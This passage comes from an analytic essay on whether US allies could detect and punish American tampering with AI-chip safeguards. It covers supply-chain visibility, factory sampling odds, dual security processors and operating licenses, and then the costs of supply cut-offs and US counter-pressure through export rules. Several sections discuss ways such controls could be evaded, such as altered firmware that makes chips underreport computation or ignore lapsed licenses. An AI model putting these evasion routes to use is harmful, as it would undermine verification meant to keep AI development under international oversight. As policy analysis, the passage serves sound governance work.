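ASML's position is the safest. 张 reports that TSMC plans to adopt ASML's next generation of EUV machines (High-NA) in 2030. If Substrate or another company demonstrates a rival machine before then, chipmakers would still have to rebuild their processes around it. Moving factories to Arizona doesn't reduce this dependence, because each one needs its own ASML machines, along with mask blanks and photoresist that come largely from Japan. By 2030, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan will probably have the longest-lasting leverage over American chipmaking,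 while Taiwan's leverage, which takes effect fastest, will have weakened.

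## How partners in the supply chain could detect tampering

Allies that help make a chip also learn something about it. TSMC receives the full layout of every chip it fabricates, and SK Hynix knows how many memory stacks it has sold. Washington gathers information from traffic through American hubs, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Shared production could similarly give other governments information about American chips. They would learn a lot about the hardware but very little about the software that later runs on it.

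### What each partner can see

| Partner | What it can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, fabrication | The layout of every layer and the number of wafers | Why the designer chose that layout |
| Taiwan, packaging | Every piece of silicon and memory that goes into a package | What the finished chip does in a data center |
| Testing firms in several countries | How the chip behaves in the agreed tests | How it behaves in conditions nobody tested |
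| South Korea, memory | How many stacks its firms sell, and to whom | The processor beside them |
| Netherlands, lithography | Where each EUV machine is and whether it is running | Whether a chip's safeguards match the agreed design |
| Japan, mask blanks and chemicals | How much material each factory buys | The patterns the factory prints |

Companies hold most of this information, so their governments would need legal powers to demand it. TSMC would probably resist, since its business depends on customers trusting it with their designs.

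A *hardware Trojan* is a hidden, malicious change to a circuit. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) reports that careful analysis of the design files can find a Trojan added during design. Trojans added at the factory are much harder to find because the customer has no chip known to be clean for comparison. The study looked for Trojans in images of chips' magnetic fields, but it tested this method only on programmable chips used as stand-ins and left out several subtler kinds of alteration.

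This is fairly good news for allies who worry about the United States, which mostly designs chips and has others make them. Taiwanese chipmakers could look for a change in files they already hold. But those files show the shapes on each layer without the designers' reasons for them, and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary engineering choice. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers later found that the agency's unexplained changes to one part of DES had made it stronger against a then-secret method of attack. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that designers justify every choice to an international review, so that a choice with no good explanation stands out.

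None of these partners sees the software updates that the designer issues after delivery. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, can change what the safeguards report without any change to the hardware. An American agency could therefore run altered firmware in its own data centers on chips that had passed every check in Taiwan.

*Secure boot*, which prevents a chip from running system software without an approved digital signature, is a partial remedy. The chip's vendor normally approves the software, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it may be feasible to give that authority to whoever is checking compliance. Partners could then review each update before any chip would run it. Urgent security fixes would have to wait for this review, and reviewers can miss subtle flaws in software, just as they can in circuits.

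### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie have a detailed plan in which an international body, the member states, or both would oversee production. They would put the safeguards in a "guarantee processor", a separate security chip that monitors the AI chip, and they focus on how factories make that processor.

Where possible, the factory would lock its machines to the agreed design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorize any other design. Observers, for instance one from each major bloc, would be present at all times, and staff would be screened for links to intelligence agencies. Finished processors would be randomly assigned to different testing facilities not run by the manufacturer and would travel in tamper-evident packaging.

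Inspectors would then pick finished devices at random, perhaps one in 1,000. They would test how each one behaves, check that it disables itself when tampered with, and image its circuits in detail to compare them with the agreed design. Customers would also receive devices at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a particular batch.

An attacker would have to get past all of these checks. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and that an attacker would do better to look for a weakness outside the factory. They are probably right, but for a producer state the easier target could be firmware on chips in its own buildings.

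No chip factory works like this today. Foreign officials would be inside plants that also make chips for other customers, where they might see trade secrets. A separate production line for the guarantee processor would reduce the problem, at some cost.

### How many altered chips a sample would catch

Suppose that inspectors examine a random fraction p of all chips, and that n of the chips are altered. Each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

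1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote, where they mislabel it as the chance that *none* is sampled, but they use it correctly. With one chip in 1,000 sampled, they calculate a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. The same formula gives much worse odds for smaller batches:

| Altered chips | Chance of catching one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one, sampling 1 in 100 |
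|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Whether 9.5 percent is good enough depends on what the altered chips are for. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state would need to compromise many chips to break rules on AI development, such as a cap on training runs. A few might be enough to break rules on how people use or modify a finished model, and one might be enough to get a powerful model out of the system. Sampling is therefore good at catching preparations for a secret training run but nearly useless against the theft of one model.

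The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognize any altered chip they sample. This requires checking a scanned chip against its design description, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. Detailed imaging is also expensive, so Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to image only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, and only imaging could reveal the change, the effective sampling rate would be 1 in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips would then fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent.

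Assigning chips to customers at random makes up for much of this. Suppose that the American government buys 5 percent of all governed chips and wants 1,000 altered ones for itself. If it can't choose which chips it receives, the factory has to alter about 20,000 to get 1,000 into government buildings. Even if inspectors sampled only 1 in 10,000 chips, they would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. A government that wanted to spy on one particular foreign buyer would have the same difficulty.

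Sampling can't reveal a weakness in the agreed design itself, because every chip would match that design. It also misses anything done to a chip after it leaves the factory. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips and their owners, with random inspections in data centers. The same formula applies to these inspections, as long as the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

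### Parts from rival blocs

Countries that don't trust each other's factories could each make part of the safeguard. In one version of this proposal, Aarne and Petrie would put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, both built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

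The two processors would still need a protective enclosure that both sides trust, to guard the part that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think it would be tolerable for this to raise the overhead from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

In another version, each bloc builds the enclosures around the other bloc's chips, so each has a reason to make its enclosures hard to break. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for the processor itself, because the bloc that made it might be able to use a hidden flaw in the processor's operating-license system to restrict the other bloc's chips.

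The two-processor design was proposed with rivals in mind, but it might suit worried allies even better. A European or Japanese firm could supply the second processor, which would be far simpler than an AI chip, so an older factory outside the United States might be able to make it. American firms would still supply most of the design software. The two processors would detect a discrepancy without showing which of them was at fault, and an accidental bug would lock the device just as a backdoor would.

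### Tamper-evident hardware when the suspect made the chip

Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware by considering who might attack the chips. Companies that want to avoid license fees mostly attack a chip's software, and good existing security can largely stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can attempt some physical attacks. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for them. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

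Tamper-evident seals work well against a government that tampers with finished chips. However, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from governments, because a single change can spread through a whole production run. A seal would not reveal such a change, because the change is already in the chip when the factory seals it. To catch a producer state, partners need design reviews, production records and reference chips as well as seals.

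Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus more on where chips are than on their circuits. They would count chips at the fabrication plant, then track them with inspections, cameras or location checks built into the chip. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. TSMC's packaging records would show how many processors it had finished, and Korean memory sales would provide a rough check, because each GB300 processor takes eight stacks of memory. If the United States declared far fewer chips than it had received, its partners could notice without opening any of them. Once factories in Arizona both make and package chips, Taiwan's government will have a harder time getting a count of finished processors.

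Production checks are only part of the system that Baker and colleagues describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, and expect that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into the AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
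- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If the suspect designed the chips, their built-in features are the least reliable layer, though someone else could supply the sensors. If American facilities reported only a third of their computation, their electricity use might reveal the underreporting, whatever their chips reported. But Ansari points out that power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way.

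Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, and Scher and Thiergart think both could cover chip production as well. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the tampering and how loyal those people are. Engineers would have to write the altered firmware and staff would have to install it, but a government could restrict the work to a small group with security clearances.

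Washington could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. But armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of classified data centers, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of tampering.

### From a flaw to a culprit

Suppose Dutch engineers find a flaw that lets a chip underreport its computation. The flaw could be a mistake, something a company did for its own reasons, or something a government ordered. The physical evidence might look the same in all three cases.

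Mistakes are common enough that a company accused of tampering could credibly blame one. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. They also describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. An accused company can say that it has found a bug and is fixing it, or it can deny the accusation, as Nvidia did when China alleged that its H20 chip had a backdoor.

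Altered firmware that carries the vendor's digital signature is good evidence that the firmware came from the vendor or someone with the vendor's key, but it doesn't show who ordered the change. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to separate a company's violation from its government's. A government can usually detect a violation on its own territory sooner than foreigners can, so if it reports the company, the company is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, the government may be complicit. The reporting duty puts useful pressure on a government that wants to look honest. However, it could wrongly implicate a government that didn't know about the violation, and a guilty government could report a contractor to protect itself.

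The best evidence of a government order would probably come from spying, perhaps from an intercepted message or a source inside the program. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to use their intelligence agencies this way, as they have done to find undeclared nuclear sites. But publishing the evidence could expose the source, and other governments would have trouble checking it. Many allies also rely on the United States for much of their intelligence, which would be a problem if the United States were the suspect.

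Partners could respond to ambiguous evidence gradually instead of ignoring it or immediately punishing someone for it. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful responses: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters, and partial penalties. The suspect's reaction at each step would also be evidence, since a government that quickly opened its records would look more innocent than one that spent months arguing about access.

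### The EUV machine that may or may not be in China

A dispute in 2026 showed that allies can struggle to agree even on the location of a machine the size of a school bus. Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* cited people familiar with the talks, who said US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. Export restrictions have always barred ASML from shipping these machines there.

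After an April meeting with Lutnick, ASML circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. In it, ASML said that it automatically detects any interruption, abnormal behavior or lost connection, and that customers can't move a machine without its help. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) adds that the most advanced models weigh 180 tons, which would make one difficult to smuggle.

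Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent China both equipment for transporting EUV machines and components that could go into them. ASML denied it. The officials refused to show proof because the information and its sources were too sensitive, and wouldn't say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine.

By July, ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. The Dutch trade minister said his government was not investigating. Some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought parts might have, perhaps through suppliers or other third parties.

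The dispute was still publicly unresolved in November, when IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that ASML had shipped no EUV machines to China. By then the two governments were arguing about a bill in Congress that would force allies to match American export controls.

ASML's records seem more convincing than Lutnick's concern, at least for complete machines. They are also about as good as industrial records get, because they cover only 340 very large machines that ASML monitors and maintains. But they came from the company under suspicion, and a list of machines can't show where every component went. Doubts about motives added to the distrust. The Economist reported that some European officials and executives suspected Washington of trying to push ASML to move more of its business to America.

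If the Netherlands accused the United States of altering chips, the roles would be reversed and the facts would be harder to check, because the case would involve millions of chips instead of 340 machines and the United States would hold the crucial records. The Dutch might have to choose between exposing a source and asking Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take their word for it.

### What this means for d

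In the inequality for deterrence, *d* is the chance of convincing exposure, which is the chance that partners find the tampering multiplied by the chance that they can then persuade other governments. The 63 percent in Aarne and Petrie's example is only the chance of detection, and only for changes to the hardware. Full production oversight could make it very risky to alter chips in large numbers. Altering firmware in a government's own data centers would be much safer for the offender, and in that case *d* could be small even under a well-run agreement. Today *d* would be close to zero in most cases, because neither the chips nor the inspectors exist.

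The longer tampering continues, though, the more likely partners are to find it. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, they have about a 41 percent chance of finding it within five years. If they then have an even chance of persuading other governments, *d* is about 0.2. Both inputs are invented, like those in the earlier example, where tampering was worth $10 billion, a complete cut-off cost $200 billion, and *d* was 0.5. In that example, the threat worked if the chance that allies would act was above 10 percent. With *d* at 0.2, that chance would have to be above 25 percent.

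The offender also has to guess at *d*, and it can't know whether one of its engineers has talked to a foreign government. How much evidence allies need also depends on the response they are considering. Allies who would want near-certainty before stopping all chip shipments might delay a delivery of spare parts on much weaker evidence.

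## What a supply cut-off would cost, and how soon

Partners who caught the United States tampering could do anything from asking for an inspection to withholding finished chips. The harshest penalties aren't always the quickest to take effect. Blocking sales of ASML's machines would be a drastic step for the Dutch government, yet American chip supplies might not shrink for a year or more. A halt in Korean memory shipments could affect American data centers within a few months.

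### The penalties, from mild to severe

| Penalty | Who could impose it | When American chip supplies would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an inspection | Any partner | Never, unless something follows |
| Slower export licensing | Any partner | Weeks for chips and memory, a year or more for machines |
| No servicing or spare parts | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Gradually, over several months to a year or more |
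| No new machines | Netherlands, Japan | One to three years |
| No materials | Japan | Weeks to about a year, depending on stocks |
| No memory | South Korea | Weeks to a few months |
| No finished wafers or packages | Taiwan | Weeks to a few months |

The times are rough guesses, and a company that saw the dispute coming could lengthen most of them by building up stocks.

A demand for inspection does the United States no harm by itself, but a refusal would give the partners a reason to go further. Slower licensing is the mildest penalty that affects supplies. Officials can ask for more paperwork and take three months over a permit that used to take two weeks. Washington would have trouble proving that the delay was a punishment, and the government responsible could end it in a day.

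Withholding servicing would take effect slowly because chipmaking machines wear out slowly. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. EUV machines probably need more maintenance because tin from their light source gradually dirties the mirrors, but there is little public evidence on how long one would run without ASML's help. The US government could also try to keep ASML's San Diego light-source division servicing EUV machines.

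A ban on new machines would mainly delay future factories, such as TSMC's third in Arizona, and buyers can stock up if they have warning. The American Enterprise Institute report says that Chinese chipmakers had about two years to stock up before the Netherlands tightened its controls in September 2024. It estimates that they bought nearly 90 advanced immersion machines in 2024 alone.

Materials run out sooner, but how soon depends on the material. Photoresist usually keeps for a few months to a year, so a factory can't store several years' supply. Gases and mask blanks keep longer. TSMC's safety stocks would delay the damage, and wafers that had already passed their last printing step would still become chips.

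Memory would probably run out faster because it is so scarce in 2026 that few buyers can have large reserves. Finished wafers would probably run out quickly too. American companies want to install AI chips as soon as they can get them, so they have little beyond what is in transit or waiting for a data center.

A buyer that expects a cut-off can prepare much better for it by stockpiling. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute report says most of them used TSMC-made silicon that Huawei had imported before American sanctions took effect. A government planning to tamper with chips would know that a cut-off was possible long before its allies did, and could quietly build a reserve.

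### What happened when American engineers left Wuhan

The best evidence on withheld servicing comes from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash memory. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping Chinese firms use it. By the following week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. ASML told its American employees to stop supporting any customer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. TrendForce also described a series of resignations at YMTC by American citizens who had helped develop its manufacturing process.

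YMTC kept producing, but its expansion plans suffered almost at once. According to an industry source cited in Pan's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC slashes equipment orders amid US sanctions*, within about four months the company had cancelled up to 70 percent of its orders from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker. The new rules didn't stop Naura from selling to YMTC, but Naura's machines were presumably of little use without the American ones YMTC had planned to install beside them.

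The loss of spare parts caused problems more slowly. According to South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties*, YMTC worked with Chinese toolmakers on replacements for Lam components, including the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place during etching. These need regular replacement, and Lam had stopped supplying them.

The effect on YMTC's market share took about a year to appear. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports that YMTC's progress began to falter in the second half of 2023. According to the article, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, attributed this to a lack of etching and deposition tools for new production lines. Foreign toolmakers had also stopped all servicing of the Wuhan site.

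A year later, in September 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported TechInsights' finding that YMTC's latest products rivaled those of the market leaders, although the company still depended on ASML and Lam equipment. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) mentions more defects and lower yields with Chinese tools, and Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that one chip made with them had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version. But YMTC has since built a third factory in Wuhan with more than half of its equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

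YMTC's experience may understate what strict enforcement could do. Fuller (2023) found that the American government licensed equipment sales to China surprisingly loosely in the first year. American toolmakers' sales there fell for almost nine months and then jumped. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, ordered machines that were ostensibly for its older factories but could plausibly be used only in its most advanced one. Allied officials would have to watch for similar tricks from American buyers, who have many more foreign subsidiaries to order through.

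The United States makes its own etching and deposition equipment, the kind YMTC missed most, but it has no substitute for ASML's lithography machines. China hasn't found a good one either. Chinese suppliers have gained quickly in etching and cleaning, but their share of lithography is only about 18 percent and they have no EUV machines on the market. An American factory without lithography servicing would therefore probably keep running for months with more faults and idle time, as YMTC did, but recovery would be harder.

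### The reported switch in ASML's machines

ASML might be able to disable its machines remotely as well as keep its engineers at home. Pham and Scholten cite reports of a "kill switch" for use after a hostile takeover. The claim became widely known through a 2024 news report that relied on unnamed sources. TSMC's former chairman, Mark Liu, has said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", but Pham and Scholten interpret this as a remark about TSMC's supply network, so it doesn't confirm that a switch exists.

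ASML has assured Washington that it would notice any interruption in its EUV machines, which implies that it monitors them remotely. This is some indirect support for the claim that ASML can also disable them remotely, though it could have the first ability without the second. It isn't publicly known whether ASML could disable a machine that a factory had disconnected, or how long the owner would need to get it running again. It is also unclear whether the remote switch would cover machines in Arizona, or whether the Dutch government could order ASML to use it.

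If the switch does exist, using it against the United States would stop production much faster than a ban on new machines. But it would disable machines owned by TSMC, one of ASML's most important customers, over something the US government did. Every other chipmaker would then want machines that ASML couldn't turn off.

### New chips stop, but the old ones keep running

All these penalties affect chips that the United States doesn't yet have. Its *installed stock*, the AI chips already running in its data centers, would keep working. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so wear would reduce the stock only slowly.

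What the United States would lose is growth. If its stock normally doubles every T months, then after m months without deliveries it has

2^(−m/T)

of what it would otherwise have had. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. That figure describes how much capacity the industry adds each quarter. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate, so nine months is a reasonable value for T. An older estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* has total capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means a doubling every seven months.

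The table shows the result for both rates. Its last column shows a partial cut-off in which half of the usual deliveries still arrive.

| Months since deliveries stopped | Stock doubles every 9 months | Stock doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months, half of deliveries arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 55% | 81% |
| 12 | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 24 | 16% | 9% | 58% |

After a year, the United States would have only 40 percent of the computing power it had expected. These are large losses for an industry that, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is already investing close to $1 trillion a year. Companies would save the money they had meant to spend on chips, but their data centers would be half empty and they would have to turn customers away.

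The months in the table count from the day deliveries stop. If the Netherlands banned sales of new machines but deliveries continued normally for 18 months, the loss two years after the ban would be the table's figure for six months, not 24. Delays can also do damage, even if no shipment is refused. If Taiwan held every shipment of chips for an extra three months, the American stock would stay three months behind, with about 79 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, for as long as the delay lasted.

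Whether the loss comes soon enough to deter tampering depends on how quickly the government would get what it wants from it. Stealing a model might take only a few days. Exceeding a cap on training runs might take a few months, but the government already has the chips it needs and would keep them through a complete halt in supply. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power doesn't go to the leading AI developers, so a determined government could also take over chips that now do less important work. In both cases, the government would have what it wanted before the shortage hurt it much, and probably before anyone caught it.

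A cut-off threatens a long-term lead more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every nine months, China would catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because China's own chip production is limited. Still, a government that tampered with chips to stay ahead of China could lose that lead in a long cut-off.

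### Licenses that lapse

Some proposed safeguards would affect chips that a supply cut-off can't. A chip with an *operating license* would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital signature. In the simplest version described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the government of the country where a chip runs signs the license for that chip. This would help governments control companies on their territory, but it would not restrain the governments themselves.

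Aarne and Petrie also describe a version in which any one of several major states could sign the license that keeps a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects each signatory from the others, but it also makes the license useless against a signatory that tampers, because the United States could sign for its own chips.

The license would need more signatures to work against a producer state. Suppose that n states can sign and that a chip needs k signatures. The offender will sign for itself, so its chips stop only if n − k + 1 of the other states refuse. With five signatories, the possibilities are:

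| Signatures needed | How many of the other four states must refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than four, so the chips never stop |
| 2 | All four |
| 3 | Three |
| 4 | Two |
| 5 | Any one |

A refusal to renew operating licenses could shut down the offender's whole installed stock of chips within three months, if the licenses expired as quickly as firmware updates would under Aarne and Petrie's proposal. They propose that all of the approving states sign each update and that it expire after, for example, three months. A chip that didn't receive a new update or an extension in time would lock itself.

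Governments could abuse such a switch. They might threaten a country's entire AI industry over a trade dispute, or force a leading developer to share its technology. If three states controlled the system by majority vote, any two could make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the safeguards and then uses the switch against everyone else by refusing to sign updates for their chips.

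Aarne and Petrie's main answer to abuse is to require wide consent before anyone's chips stop. In the firmware system, if the states couldn't agree on a new update, a majority of them, or even a single state, could extend the current one. Aarne and Petrie would also consider letting small clusters of chips run anything, and permanently allowing some approved uses, such as running models already confirmed to be safe. These protections would limit the harm from abuse, but they would also help an offender. Requiring three of five signatures for a license seems a reasonable compromise, because no single rival could shut down a country's chips and an offender couldn't keep its own running without other states' consent.

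A larger problem is that the offender may have disabled the license too. If a government can alter firmware to make chips underreport their computation, it can probably also make them ignore an expired license. A second security processor from another country would make this harder. Even without one, the license could shut down American chips that nobody had altered, including most of those in commercial data centers. The government could replace them with chips that had no license check, but it would need factories to make the replacements. A license would therefore work best together with a supply cut-off.

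The United States would also have to accept in advance that foreign governments could turn off chips that its companies and perhaps its armed forces depend on. Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like this unless they become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

### What the punisher loses

The American controls of 2022 cost the United States fairly little. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) estimated that four American equipment makers would lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year, or about 3 to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. Applied Materials warned of a $400 million loss in one quarter, according to AJOT's *Chip industry braces for 'heavy blow' from China export curbs*. The later jump in sales that Fuller describes suggests that the companies recovered at least part of these losses.

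Taiwan would risk far more than the United States. North American customers bring in roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue, and they include nearly all the large buyers of its most advanced chips. No other group of customers could fill the factories that make those chips. A complete halt in sales to North America would threaten the company's survival within months, and TSMC is much more important to Taiwan's economy than Applied Materials is to America's.

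SK Hynix depends on American customers almost as much. They accounted for about 70 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025. If it lost them, though, it could convert some of its production to ordinary memory, which is also in short supply, and sell to other buyers. It would lose money on the change, but much less than if it had to halt production. That advantage will disappear when the shortage ends.

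ASML makes a much smaller share of its sales directly to the United States, roughly a sixth of its total in 2024. Its indirect exposure is larger because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy its machines partly to serve American customers. Withholding only servicing would cost ASML less. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026. If a sixth of that came from the United States, freezing that work would cost ASML about €550 million a quarter.

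Allied companies also need the chips they would withhold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. If TSMC stopped making them, data centers in Europe, Japan and South Korea would run short too. Taiwan could try to stop only shipments to the United States, but Nvidia and its American competitors own the designs and decide who may buy the chips. TSMC would also be cutting off one of its own suppliers, since it uses Nvidia processors to calculate the patterns on its masks.

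## How the United States could hit back

An ally that cut off supplies would lose sales, and the United States could then impose much larger losses on it. This is *counter-pressure*, meaning anything a punished state does in return to make the punisher stop. The United States can apply it inside and outside the chip industry. Its options inside the industry seem powerful, but several would worsen the shortage it was trying to end.

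### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the rule, lists 11 versions, each for a different mix of products, destinations and buyers. Two of them, both for chipmaking equipment, date from December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

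The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Under the main rule for chipmaking machines, a foreign company needs an American license if all of these are true:

1. The machine is on a list of controlled equipment, which includes EUV machines.
2. The machine depends on American technology. It may derive directly from certain American technology or software, come from a plant whose main equipment does, or contain a part from such a plant.
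3. The company knows that the machine is going to Macau or to one of the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
4. No exemption applies.

The second condition is almost always met. A machine needs to contain only one chip from a factory that used American tools to make it, and nearly every modern chip factory uses them.

A separate test concerns American parts. Foreign goods normally come under American control only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. The threshold is zero for certain chipmaking machines going to Macau or the embargoed countries. A $200 million machine with $30 million of controlled American parts, or 15 percent of its value, would fall below the usual threshold. With a threshold of zero, one controlled American chip worth $50 would bring the machine under American control.

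In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted 33 countries from these license requirements. Its list, in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. CustomsMobile's December 2025 copy of the supplement lists the same countries, and Timewell reported that Japan was still exempt in October 2026. In exchange, Washington wants countries to impose their own controls. Under another clause, the zero threshold for one class of lithography machine doesn't apply if the exporting country controls that machine itself.

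Washington could withdraw an exemption quickly. The rule that created the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect three days before its official publication. Companies had until the end of that month to comply with most of the equipment provisions, while the public could comment until the end of January.

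A company that ignores the rule risks large fines, and its managers risk up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei without a license. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no American business, but the US government can also forbid anyone to supply the offender with American goods, a risk few companies in the chip industry could take. When it did this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks.

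### The rule applied to an ASML machine

An EUV machine contains a light source from San Diego and many chips, so it easily meets the first two conditions. Without the Dutch exemption, ASML would need an American license to send one to China, though Dutch export controls would block the sale either way. The rule wouldn't apply to a machine going to Taiwan or Arizona, because it wouldn't meet the third condition.

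The rule can therefore block ASML's deliveries but can't compel them. If the Dutch government blocked shipments to Arizona, Washington could respond by blocking shipments elsewhere, and ASML could obey both governments by shipping nothing.

Washington could still use the rule to threaten ASML's other sales. China accounted for 33 percent of them in 2025, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026). By ending the Dutch exemption and adding older machines to the list, the United States could take away most of that Chinese business without losing any chips itself. It can make this threat only while ASML still has Chinese sales to lose. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would force allies to match American controls, would end many of those sales in advance and leave Washington with much less to threaten.

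The light source gives Washington a more direct way to retaliate, one that doesn't depend on the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Everything inside the United States is subject to American export controls, so the Commerce Department could stop light sources from leaving San Diego. Once ASML had used up its stock, it couldn't finish any EUV machines. But then TSMC, Samsung and Intel wouldn't get new machines. If the Dutch had only delayed spare parts for Arizona, blocking the light sources would make a partial shortage much larger.

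Restricting exports of American parts also gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying them. The Centre for European Reform (2024) wrote that Washington feared European chip-equipment firms would respond to one-sided controls by removing American technology from their supply chains. Replacing the light source would take ASML many years, too long to help it during a dispute. But the risk of losing customers makes the United States less likely to restrict exports over something minor.

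### Design software, factory tools and AI chips

Engineers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan design chips with American software, which typically needs a license key that expires. The December 2024 rule applies the same controls to a key as to the software, even when the key renews an old license. Washington could therefore stop an ally's engineers from using programs already on their computers. In May 2025 it ordered the main suppliers to stop selling design software to China, and lifted the order about five weeks later.

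If the United States cut off access to chip-design software, factories could keep making existing designs, so the damage would build up slowly. TSMC also needs this software to prepare its manufacturing processes for American customers. Cutting off Samsung's or SK Hynix's designers would cause the United States less trouble at first, but it would delay the next generation of memory for American AI chips.

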